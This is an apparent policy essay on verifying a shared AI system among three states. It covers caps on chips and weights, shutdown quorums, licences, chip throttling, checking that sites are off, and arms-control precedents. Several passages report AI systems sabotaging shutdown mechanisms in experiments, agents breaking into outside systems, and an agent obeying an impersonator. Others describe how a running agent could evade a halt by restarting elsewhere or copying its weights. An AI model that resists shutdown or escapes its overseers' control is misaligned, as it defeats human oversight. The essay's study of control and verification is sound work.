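Training methods that work across several countries make a cap on chips easier to accept but a cap on weights harder to keep. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes new methods that reduce communication between sites, often by a factor of up to 500. Startups have used them to train models of about 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, combined their results only once every 38 minutes. As of mid-2025, such models still performed worse than others of their size, but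 A, B and C could use the same methods over much better connections.

These methods usually give each site a complete copy of the model. The sites train their copies on different data and then combine the results. A, B and C could therefore hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the chips while each held all of the weights. To divide the weights as well, they would have to run different parts of one model in different countries, and those parts would need to exchange data constantly. Researchers do not yet know whether they can reduce that traffic as much as the traffic between complete copies.

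The paper distinguishes this kind of distributed training, which one organisation coordinates, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. In the most extreme version, a new computer can join without anyone's approval and get what it needs from the others. Nobody had fully achieved this by 2025. If someone does, no party will be able to make a complete declaration, because no party will know who has joined.

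Publishing the weights would end any cap on them, since anyone could then download a copy. A cap on chips would still have some value. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that serving a powerful model to many users takes specialised chips, which most people cannot afford.

That protection weakens as developers find more efficient methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs all of A's 120,000 declared chips to train today would need about 13,000 in two years, which A could hide much more easily.

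Declarations can also become incomplete even if no party cheats. In 2026, AI agents at more than one company got into outside computer systems without authorisation. An agent that can do this might start programs, or in principle a copy of its own model, on a computer that no party has declared.

Hardware is the most promising of the five approaches for weights. If flexHEGs worked, they might make it possible to cap weights by capping the devices that can decrypt them, which inspectors can count. But flexHEGs are not ready, so for now the sceptics are right that nobody can verify where the weights are.

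Two experiments would show whether this could change. Researchers could repeat the 2018 tests on a modern language model with a third of its weights missing, and offer a prize to whoever restored it most cheaply. They could also load an encrypted model into a prototype flexHEG and hand the device to a well-funded laboratory, whose engineers would have a year to extract the weights.

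## Can several parties order a shutdown and confirm it?

Even if A, B and C knew where all the chips and weights were, shutting down the joint system and confirming it would require someone with the authority to order a halt, someone with the physical means to carry it out, and evidence for the others that it happened. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposed an early version of joint shutdown, in which countries including the United States, Britain and China would share an off-switch able to deactivate AI systems worldwide. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) raises two questions that apply to any such switch: who holds it and who decides to use it.

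### Stops in 2026, and who could confirm them

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its authority to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had the means to carry out the order. Anthropic had released one of the models, Claude Fable 5, to the public only three days earlier. According to Perez, officials cited a way to bypass the model's safeguards but published neither the order nor its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, but it complied. It restored access in stages after training a filter that blocked the method.

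Customers could confirm part of the shutdown themselves, because Fable 5 stopped responding to their requests. They could not tell whether Anthropic's American staff were still running the models internally, which the order did not forbid.

OpenAI's stops that summer also differed in how much outsiders could see. It delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and anyone could see that the model was not yet available. In August it announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, moved the model into isolated test environments, and continued developing it. These steps took place inside the company, so outsiders apparently had only OpenAI's word for them.

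Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February 2026 and froze some of its training environments in April, but disclosed neither until the end of August. Outsiders did not notice these pauses for months, so they would not notice if a developer falsely claimed to have paused.

The law does little to help. Perez explains that the EU's AI Act requires the companies that supply and use a high-risk system to notify one another and the authorities when something goes wrong, and gives them up to 15 days to report most serious incidents. But nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require developers to preserve the model's weights and records. The bill had not passed by October, and it would give the power to one government.

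### Six places to stop a running system

There is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt an AI agent. Different companies usually control these places, and some activity can continue after a halt at any one of them.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can carry on |
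|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The program, by retrying or finding another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Company using the agent, or a cloud company | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with requests already sent |
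| The chips | Chipmaker or regulator | Chips already sold, since export controls cover buying them, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the building, such as payments already made |

Perez found no law or other instrument that provides for a halt at several of these places at once. None in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply.

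A, B and C would rely most on the chips and the power supply, because a halt there needs no cooperation from the AI system. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and resistance was much rarer in more realistic tests, but the results are still a good reason not to send the halt order through the model itself.

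An agent can also obey too readily. Perez describes another case, in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to delete its files, hand over its administrative privileges and shut itself down. A joint switch would therefore have to check a cryptographic signature from each party that ordered a halt.

If an operator cuts an agent's power first, investigators may lose the records they need, and payments or messages already on their way will still arrive. The parties could instead cancel the agent's passwords and digital keys, then save its records, and then cut the power. In an emergency they might have to cut the power immediately.

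### How many parties should have to agree

Suppose A, B and C each watch the joint system and decide independently whether to call for a halt. Each calls for one with probability 0.8 when it is needed and 0.05 when it is not. These invented numbers illustrate how much depends on the quorum.

If any one of the three parties can order a halt, they miss an emergency only when all three fail to order one. Each has a 20 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But a false alarm causes a halt if even one party acts on it. Each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, which makes the chance of a needless halt 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent.

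| Votes required | Needed halts missed | False alarms that cause a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.8 per cent | 14.3 per cent |
| Any two of three | 10.4 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| All three | 48.8 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

Requiring all three votes would be a poor safeguard because the parties would miss nearly half of all emergencies. The choice between one vote and two depends on how often false alarms happen and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If there are 100 false alarms for every real emergency, a two-vote rule is best when missing an emergency does about 2 to 141 times as much harm as halting needlessly. If the ratio is above 141, any one party should be able to halt the system. People who think a runaway AI could kill everyone would put the ratio far above that, while a government whose hospitals run on the system might put it lower.

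The figure of 0.8 may be too high. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks specially, so these are not detection rates for real emergencies. But if A, B and C all relied on one monitor that missed half of all emergencies, they would miss at least half under any quorum rule.

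### Allies, bystanders and hold-outs

The table assumes that the parties judge independently, which rivals and allies rarely do. If B always votes with A, the two of them decide every outcome under the two-vote rule, and the quorum gives C no protection even though C holds one of the three votes. The parties then miss 20 per cent of needed halts and order a needless one in 5 per cent of false alarms, the same rates as if A decided alone.

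A party may also refuse to vote for any halt because it gains from keeping the system running. If A does this, the two-vote rule halts the system only when B and C both vote to halt, so the parties fail to halt it in 36 per cent of emergencies. If the rule requires all three votes, they fail in every emergency.

Letting any party act alone avoids this, but each may then wait for another to act. Perez describes a man caught at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside the escalator, and he died ten days later. If A, B and C each expected another party to act, and the chance that each would call for a shutdown fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the share of emergencies missed under the one-vote rule would rise from 0.8 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

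These calculations also assume that the system stops once enough parties have voted. If B and C order a halt and A refuses, A can keep running the system on its 120,000 declared chips as long as it has a full copy of the weights, even without a hidden hall. The system would then run on 40 per cent of its original chips, and A would have sole control of it. To prevent this, the parties would have to divide or encrypt the model beforehand so that A cannot run it alone.

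Encryption could at least stop A from restarting the system after a power cut. The parties would store the weights in encrypted form and share the key among themselves. For a two-of-three rule, they can use a method that mathematicians call secret sharing:

1. A trusted device turns the key into a number and marks it on the vertical axis of a graph.
2. It draws a line through that point at a random slope.
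3. It gives each party the position of one other point on the line.

Two points determine a line, so any two parties can combine their points to draw it and find the key where it crosses the axis. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere.

When A's chips lose power, the working copy of the weights disappears from their memory, and A cannot load it again without help from B or C. The encryption does not stop chips that stay powered. Also, once two parties have rebuilt the key, either can keep a copy. To prevent this, they would have to combine their points inside a device that never releases the key, such as a guarantee processor. Engineers have proposed these processors but have not yet built one to withstand attacks by a state.

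### Signatures before a run starts

Some designs keep an AI system off unless the parties approve it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes the simplest, a program that starts only after several users have entered their passwords. The shared "start switch" proposed in 2024 would apply the same rule to chips.

Approving a job at the start does not let anyone stop it later, so the parties would also need licences that expire. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes licences, signed by a regulator or the other party to a treaty, that cover a fixed length of time or amount of computation. Someone could carry a new licence into a data centre on a portable drive, so the chips would not have to be online.

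With these licences, the parties sign to keep the system running rather than to halt it. If all three must sign each renewal, any one of them can halt the system by not signing, which brings back the high rate of needless halts. If only two must sign, the system halts only when two parties withhold their signatures.

Accidents matter more under this design because the system also stops when parties fail to sign. Suppose the parties renew the licence daily, and each fails to sign on one day in a hundred because of a fault or a lost connection. If all three signatures are necessary, the system stops by accident about 11 times a year. If two are enough, it stops about once in nine years. Longer licences would reduce accidental stops, but chips with a 30-day licence could run for up to 30 days after the parties decided to stop them.

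*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that, with strong political support, licences for existing chips would take one to three years to put in place, and a system for approving individual jobs would take two to five. It considers the licences very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state, although cameras might reveal the tampering. Approving individual jobs would require showing the other parties what the chips were about to compute, perhaps in enough detail to reveal valuable algorithms.

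OpenAI has introduced a small version of stopping by default. Axios reports that, since the Hugging Face attack, an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A, B and C could adopt the same rule for their 20 sites. A serious alarm would then lead to a halt unless two parties agreed in time that it was false. This would allow a fast halt without collecting votes for it, but anyone who could trigger false alarms could keep stopping the system.

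### An off-switch for 30 per cent of members

With more members, the parties could require a smaller share of votes without letting any one of them halt the system alone. If ten states shared an off-switch that about 30 per cent of them could trigger, three votes would be enough. With the same probabilities for each state, they would miss fewer than one emergency in 10,000, and about 1.2 per cent of false alarms would cause a halt. The three-of-ten rule is therefore much better than the two-of-three rule at catching emergencies and slightly worse at avoiding false alarms.

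The low threshold also makes it hard to protect a dangerous project. Eight of the ten states would have to hold back to prevent an emergency halt, so a great power and a few allies could not block one, and small states would have real influence.

But three allies that always voted together could halt the system whenever they liked. The share of false alarms that caused a halt would rise to about 5.4 per cent, and the three could use the switch to extract concessions. The design does not help A, B and C, because each of them makes up more than 30 per cent of the membership and could order a halt alone, as under the one-vote rule.

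The switch would also have to work on chips in a country that had voted against the halt. Every chip would therefore need an off-switch that the host cannot remove, and engineers have not yet shown they can build one.

### Slowing the chips down

The parties may be more willing to act on weak evidence if they can slow the system without stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes controls inside a chip that reduce the resources available to an AI model while it runs. Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown is too drastic when the danger is uncertain, and also stops harmless work on the same chips.

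A language model first processes the user's whole request, then writes its answer piece by piece. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running both phases, and varied its cache, the fast memory that holds data the chip is about to use. Reducing the cache to an eighth of its usual size slowed the first phase by up to 80 per cent and hardly affected the second. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the second phase by 80 per cent and hardly affected the first. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

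If the parties slowed all 300,000 chips by 80 per cent, the system would have the capacity of 60,000 chips at full speed. A hospital could still use it for urgent work, and the parties would have time to investigate. They could let any one party slow the system but require two votes to stop it. The one-vote rule would miss few emergencies, and its many false alarms would do less damage than if each one stopped the system.

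Slowing the system would not be enough if the AI were about to do something quick. Copying its weights to another computer, or sending one command to a power station, might take only a few minutes longer. A slowdown is also hard to confirm from outside because the chips still draw power and give off heat, so inspectors would have to time them on a known task.

The evidence for this design comes only from simulations. Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware and that the order to slow down carries a valid cryptographic signature from a trusted authority. A, B and C would have to create that authority or share its signing key.

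### Threats and overuse

Critch and Krueger warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* about overseers who halt a system too often, which could easily happen under the one-vote rule. With 20 false alarms a year, A, B and C would halt the system needlessly almost three times a year under that rule, compared with about once in seven years under the two-vote rule.

To guard against threats, they would give access to the switch only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and take it away from any that seemed to abuse it. Rivals would find this difficult, because B and C could take control of the system if they could remove A's vote by accusing A of abuse.

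Depending less on the system may be a better protection. Critch and Krueger see the danger of threats as a general reason not to build AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. If hospitals and banks in all three countries could work without the joint system for a month, a threat to stop it would have little effect, and each government would also be more willing to vote for a halt when it was needed.

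They also warn that an overseer who suspects the system is dangerous may hesitate to propose a halt, because if the others refuse, the system might learn of the proposal and make a later shutdown harder. They recommend that overseers have a way to talk in private. A, B and C would have to keep their discussions off any computer the system could reach, which would slow a vote between three capitals.

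Barnett and Scher list securing an international off-switch as an open research question, because hackers might trigger it or a misaligned AI might use it to shut down its competitors. They also leave open who should control the switch, when it should be used, and at what point AI would have spread too widely for it to work.

### Checking that a site is off

After the parties order a halt, they can best confirm it at sites they already monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort at such sites, because the operator can cut power to every chip in a building from one point. An inspector who sees the power cut can confirm the shutdown without knowing anything about the software.

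A power meter at the substation gives the first confirmation. At a site with 15,000 H100s, the chips alone use about 10.5 megawatts, so shutting them down produces an obvious drop. But 16 chips left running would use only 11 kilowatts, about 0.1 per cent of that. If the building's lights, pumps and alarms still need 200 kilowatts after the halt, those chips would add less than 6 per cent, and A could easily explain the difference. If the operator disconnects the whole building, the meter should read zero, so any remaining load would be easy to see.

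The meter measures only the power that passes through it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors also have to know about backup generators and other power sources on the site. They should disconnect and seal these, since a small diesel generator could run 16 chips. Heat provides a second check, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and a working site needs its cooling equipment. Thermal cameras could detect thousands of chips still running, but probably not a few dozen.

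Cutting off the whole building would also cut off any computers there that do other work, such as serving a hospital. In that case, the operator could unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors could check them in person or by camera. The clearest evidence would come from taking the chips out of their racks and stacking them on a table, where they have no power, cooling or network. Emptying a site of 15,000 chips would take days, so this suits a long halt better than an emergency. The parties could avoid disrupting other work by keeping other computers out of the 20 sites from the start.

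Inspectors also have to make sure the site stays off. They could seal the main switches and point cameras at them, as nuclear inspectors do with containers of uranium, and make surprise visits to check the seals. Electricity records would help B and C monitor the site between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that such records are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments can share them more easily.

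All this evidence concerns particular buildings. If every meter at A's eight sites reads zero, B and C know that 120,000 chips have stopped, but A may have moved the work to rented computers or a hidden data center before the order took effect. An agent's program is small and can restart on another server within minutes.

B and C would therefore have to look for signs of the system itself. They could watch its accounts and the websites and addresses it had contacted. They could also check whether any other large site in A began to draw more power soon after the halt. A new load of tens of megawatts would be a strong clue, but a copy running on 16 chips would barely change a large site's power use.

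The parties could rehearse most of this. Twice a year, B and C could order an unannounced halt at one of A's sites and time how long independent confirmation took. A successful drill would be weaker evidence of control as the AI became more capable. *Who Can Say No?* cites a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that preventing a critical incident today does not assure control of more capable systems later.

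### The keys to the internet's root

One shared cryptographic control has protected the internet's root zone since 2010. The root zone is the top-level directory that computers use to find the servers for endings such as .com and .uk. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, uses a master key to sign other keys, which let computers check that nobody has tampered with the directory.

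ICANN keeps the master key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Volunteers from many countries hold the means to activate the devices. Each site has seven of these volunteers, and at least three must take part before ICANN can use the device. They usually meet four times a year to approve signatures for the following months. ICANN films these ceremonies and streams them online. Seven other people hold shares of a recovery key, and any five of them can help restore the master key from a backup.

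The arrangement shows that a quorum of people from different countries can approve the use of an important key, on schedule, for more than 15 years. But in February 2020, a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by several days. That April, the pandemic stopped most key holders from travelling, so some sent ICANN the keys to their safe-deposit boxes and followed the ceremony by video. Rivals would probably not send one another their keys. ICANN also produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three.

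A, B and C would also face difficulties that the key holders don't. The key holders are technical experts who want the directory to work, not representatives of hostile governments, and both sites are in the United States. They can plan each ceremony months ahead, while an AI emergency might leave only a few hours. Anyone can check the signature a ceremony produces, but that kind of check can't prove that an AI system isn't running somewhere else.

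### The takedown and return of Emotet

Emotet was a network of computers that criminals had infected with malicious software. They sold access to these computers to other gangs, some of which used it for ransomware attacks. Several hundred servers around the world controlled the network, so police could not shut it down by switching off a single machine.

In January 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over Emotet's servers in a joint operation coordinated by Europol and Eurojust. Each could act under its own law on the machines within its reach. They redirected infected computers to police-controlled servers, and German police used the network to send an update that removed Emotet from those computers in April.

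The redirection also let the police see how many infected computers were still active and where they were, because those computers kept trying to contact their controllers. An empty server room could not have provided that evidence. B and C could do something similar after a halt by taking over the internet addresses that the joint system's agents used. They would then detect any running agent that tried to use one, unless whoever was running it had changed the addresses first.

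Emotet came back in November 2021, ten months after the takedown. Its operators used another criminal network, TrickBot, to install a new version on computers TrickBot had already infected. Police had seized the servers and cleaned the victims' machines, but they had not caught everyone who could rebuild the network.

The eight countries all wanted Emotet gone, and none was secretly helping to run it. But in the joint system, A might belong to the quorum and also keep a copy. B and C would have to keep looking for that copy throughout the halt.

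## Would adversaries admit inspectors and act on their findings?

To verify either commitment, A, B and C would have to admit officials from states they expect will cheat. Adversaries have agreed to this before. Four of their agreements, in Europe, Iran, Bosnia and Nepal, limited what each party could keep in a particular place, as a location cap would. Inspectors gained access under all four and mostly did their jobs. The European and Iranian agreements still collapsed when a government decided it no longer gained enough from them.

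### Tanks from the Atlantic to the Urals

The closest precedent for a location cap is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. It limited tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks in this area, and no country could have more than 13,300, about a third of the combined total. Regional ceilings made it harder to mass forces for a surprise attack. For example, each alliance could have only 7,500 tanks in active units in a central zone of seven countries, including Germany and Poland.

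The parties verified the treaty themselves. Each gave the others a yearly list of its equipment by unit and location. Once the reductions were over, each also had to accept yearly inspections equal in number to 15 per cent of its declared units and depots. The parties could ask to inspect undeclared places, but the host could refuse and offer other assurances. That quota suits an army with hundreds of units, but A has eight data centres and would receive about one visit a year, so A, B and C would need a much higher quota.

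By late 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. But before signing, the Soviet Union had got round the limits by moving about 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The move was legal, and the weapons moved equalled about four fifths of what the whole Warsaw Pact could keep in those three categories. Moscow also claimed that three army divisions no longer counted because it had transferred them to the navy.

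NATO governments withheld ratification of the treaty until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to count the three divisions and to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals. A could try a similar evasion by moving chips out of the joint system before its first declaration. B and C should settle the starting count before they ratify, while they have the most leverage over A.

The parties were more lenient with a later breach. In November 1995, during the first Chechen war, Russia had more weapons on the treaty's northern and southern flanks than it was allowed. The other parties agreed in 1996 to shrink the area that counted as the flanks and gave Russia until 1999 to comply. This kept Russian bases open to inspectors but also suggested that a powerful member could loosen a limit by breaking it.

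By then the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and some of its former members were joining NATO, so ceilings for two alliances made little sense. In 1999 the parties signed a new version with ceilings for each country and its territory. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped admitting inspectors and sharing data in December 2007 and formally left in November 2023, when NATO members suspended the treaty.

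In the 16 years between, the remaining parties kept inspecting one another, so they learned mostly about countries they did not fear. When Russia gathered more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in 2021, other governments followed the build-up by satellite. If A expelled its inspectors, B and C could not use satellites to count its chips instead.

### Iran's enrichment sites

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on where it could enrich uranium as well as how much. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz, and for the first ten years it could run up to 5,060 centrifuges of an old design there. It could keep about 1,000 centrifuges at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but could not use them to enrich uranium.

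The IAEA verified these limits with daily access to Natanz, electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. It also monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, much as an AI inspectorate might track chips from the factory. If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran could delay them for at most 24 days. The two sides had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a commission of the eight participants had a week to decide by five votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, its three European allies and the European Union held five of the eight votes, so they could require access even if Iran, Russia and China all objected.

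The deal's rule for restoring sanctions on Iran, known as snapback, prevented any country from vetoing their return. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions, and Russia or China would probably have vetoed new ones on Iran. Under snapback, if any participant complained of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If a permanent member vetoed that resolution, or it got too few votes, the sanctions would return.

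From January 2016, the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's main limits, apart from brief periods when it held slightly too much heavy water. The United States left the deal in May 2018 regardless. President Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. It ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021 and removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022.

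In June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its basic inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. The agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the 2015 nuclear deal's limit of 3.67 per cent and close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

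Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China. The rule worked as intended, but it did not get inspectors back into Iran. Iran later abandoned an arrangement it had made with the IAEA that September to resume inspections.

A second war began in February 2026. That June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that a new understanding between Washington and Tehran required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, and Grossi told the council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

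Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in September but have seen no other facility since. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, Arab News reports. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told its board in November that inspectors had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium almost 18 months earlier, according to HeadTopics' *تضاد دیدگاههای آژانس و ایران بر سر دسترسی به تأسیسات هستهای*.

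Iran's government blames the attacks, calling routine inspections under continuing aggression "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, the state broadcaster. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, pointed out that the closed sites are the ones the United States bombed. He said normal cooperation would require an end to the war, a diplomatic understanding and the United States fulfilling its commitments, HeadTopics reports.

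A state might conclude that registering its data centres would make them easier to bomb. Iran is weak evidence for this, because Western governments had known about Natanz and Fordow for years before the 2015 nuclear deal. It is better evidence that attacks end inspections, since the bombing left the IAEA knowing much less about Iran's uranium than before. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to admit inspectors. That might work as long as nobody carries out the threat.

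### Ceilings for Bosnia's former enemies

The Dayton peace agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, required the former warring parties to agree on ceilings for their heavy weapons within 180 days. If they failed, ratios written into the agreement would apply automatically, so no party could gain by stalling. In June 1996, in Florence, all five parties signed an agreement that used those ratios. They were Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia, Bosnia, and the two halves of Bosnia, each of which had its own army. Bosnia's ceiling was the sum of its two halves' ceilings.

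| Territory | Tanks | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 1,025 | 3,750 |
| Croatia | 410 | 1,500 |
| Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina (Bosniak and Croat) | 273 | 1,000 |
| Republika Srpska (Bosnian Serb) | 137 | 500 |

Yugoslavia and the Bosnian Serbs had fought on the same side, and together they could hold 1,162 of the 1,845 tanks, or 63 per cent. A 40 per cent cap on each party would have the same weakness if A and B were allies, since they could hold 80 per cent between them.

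The parties inspected each other, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) supplied officers from other countries to accompany them. Republika Srpska at first declared fewer weapons for destruction than outside observers thought it was required to, but corrected its declaration under pressure. By the end of October 1997 the parties had destroyed nearly 6,600 weapons.

The Bosnian factions' consent to arms limits depended heavily on outsiders. About 60,000 troops under NATO command arrived after the peace agreement, so no faction had to rely on its own tanks to survive the first year. The United States also trained and armed the Federation's army, which gave the weaker side a reason to accept limits that allowed it to grow. The two Bosnian armies merged in 2006, and by 2015 the parties had taken over running the agreement from the OSCE.

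No outside force could reassure the United States and China in this way. A, B and C could still copy the default ratios. If they agreed that the 40 per cent cap would stay in force until they settled on a new one, a party that wanted a looser cap could not get it by refusing to negotiate.

### Nepal's locked containers

Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels ended a ten-year civil war in November 2006. The Maoists moved their fighters into seven main camps and smaller sites around them, and locked their weapons in shipping containers. The army locked up the same number of its own weapons. Up to 186 unarmed United Nations monitors watched both stores, though each side kept the keys to its own containers. The monitors used cameras, an inventory and an alarm that would sound if anybody opened a container without permission.

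Both sides probably agreed because neither had to disarm before it knew how the politics would turn out. The Maoists could have reopened their weapons containers within minutes, although everyone would have known. Neither side had been able to defeat the other. The Maoists also gained seats in an interim government and the chance to run in the 2008 election, where they won more seats than any other party. The army gave up little, since it kept most of its weapons outside the containers.

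In Nepal, the UN registered about 3,500 Maoist weapons. More than 30,000 people signed up as Maoist fighters, and the UN accepted 19,602 of them after interviews. In 2009, Nepali television showed a video of the Maoist leader, Prachanda, telling his followers that the real number had been 7,000 to 8,000. Claiming a larger army gave the Maoists more influence over the peace settlement. B and C would be similarly tempted to declare broken chips as working.

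The UN mission left in January 2011, after parties in the government accused it of favouring the Maoists. A committee of Nepali politicians took over the monitoring. The army took control of the camps and containers in April 2012. About 1,400 former fighters later joined the army, and most of the others left with a cash payment.

Nepal's containers would be a good model for a long halt. A's chips could stay in A's buildings, behind A's locks, with cameras and alarms that report to B and C. A would find this easier to accept than handing over the chips. B and C would have to accept that A could switch the chips back on at any moment, and that their only protection would be being alerted when it did.

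### Why the parties agreed, and whether rivals in AI would

Nepal's two armies had each learned that they could not win. In Europe, NATO feared a Soviet tank attack. The Soviet Union could no longer afford so many tanks and accepted much deeper cuts than NATO did. A stronger party may give up an advantage that has become a burden, but the United States, which has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, does not see its lead as a burden. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

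A location cap would require Washington to give up some of that lead, at least within a joint system. Joint shutdown would require a smaller concession and addresses a danger both countries share. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could damage Chinese and American networks alike. A serious incident might persuade both governments of this, as ten years of fighting persuaded Nepal's armies. But joint shutdown is much harder to verify than a location cap.

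Each party also needs something it would lose by leaving. Iran admitted inspectors in exchange for relief from sanctions, and began to break the agreed limits a year after the United States withdrew that relief. Access to American chips would be a weak incentive for China. AsiaOne reports that, according to Bessent, Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, as they tried to build their own. A joint AI system would be a better incentive if it was clearly more useful than anything a party could run alone. But if party A used its export laws to cut off party B's access, B would have little reason to keep admitting A's inspectors.

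An outside body helped in three of the four cases, but the European treaty worked for 15 years without one. China and the United States already let the IAEA into certain civilian nuclear sites that they have offered for inspection, and both admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. These inspectors have mostly seen civilian plants, or weapons that their owners had already decided to give up. Neither government has let them examine anything as central to its power as its best AI data centres.

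The parties would also need a response to violations that works against a powerful state. NATO's troops could force a Bosnian faction to comply, but nobody could force Russia to in 2007. Snapback is the most useful model because it needs no agreement to punish. A, B and C could apply the same idea to the expiring chip licences discussed earlier. If A refused an inspection, its chips would stop when their licences ran out, unless both B and C voted to renew them. As with Iran, A might respond by expelling all the inspectors, so the licences would have to resist tampering without them.

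### How quickly a lead can change

Negotiators designed the Iran deal around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened this from two or three months to about a year, which left time for a fairly slow response. Inspectors might need 24 days to get into a suspected site, the participants another 35 to go through the deal's dispute procedure, and the Security Council 30 more, for a total of 89 days.

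If A had a full copy of the joint system's weights and a hidden hall, its breakout time would be close to zero. Splitting the model would lengthen that time. In the earlier example, A's 60,000 hidden chips needed about 67 days to rebuild the part of the model A lacked. If penalties followed Iran's timetable, A would have a complete system about three weeks before they began. To stop that, B and C would have to get into the hall and impose a penalty within two months of A starting work, and they might not notice the work for the first few weeks.

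Building an inspection system takes longer still. Twenty months passed between the signing of the European treaty and its first inspections. If the joint system's capacity doubled every nine months, it would grow more than fourfold in that time, and a cap set as a fixed number of chips would be badly out of date.

Expectations may matter more than the growth itself. Russia took 17 years to decide that the European treaty no longer suited it. A government that expects a decisive AI lead within two years might not sign at all, and one that falls behind may suspect its rival of cheating even if inspectors find nothing. The parties would be more likely to agree while neither could tell who would be ahead in a few years. They would also need to review the terms, perhaps every six months, so that a party with a complaint could seek a change without leaving the agreement.

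### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

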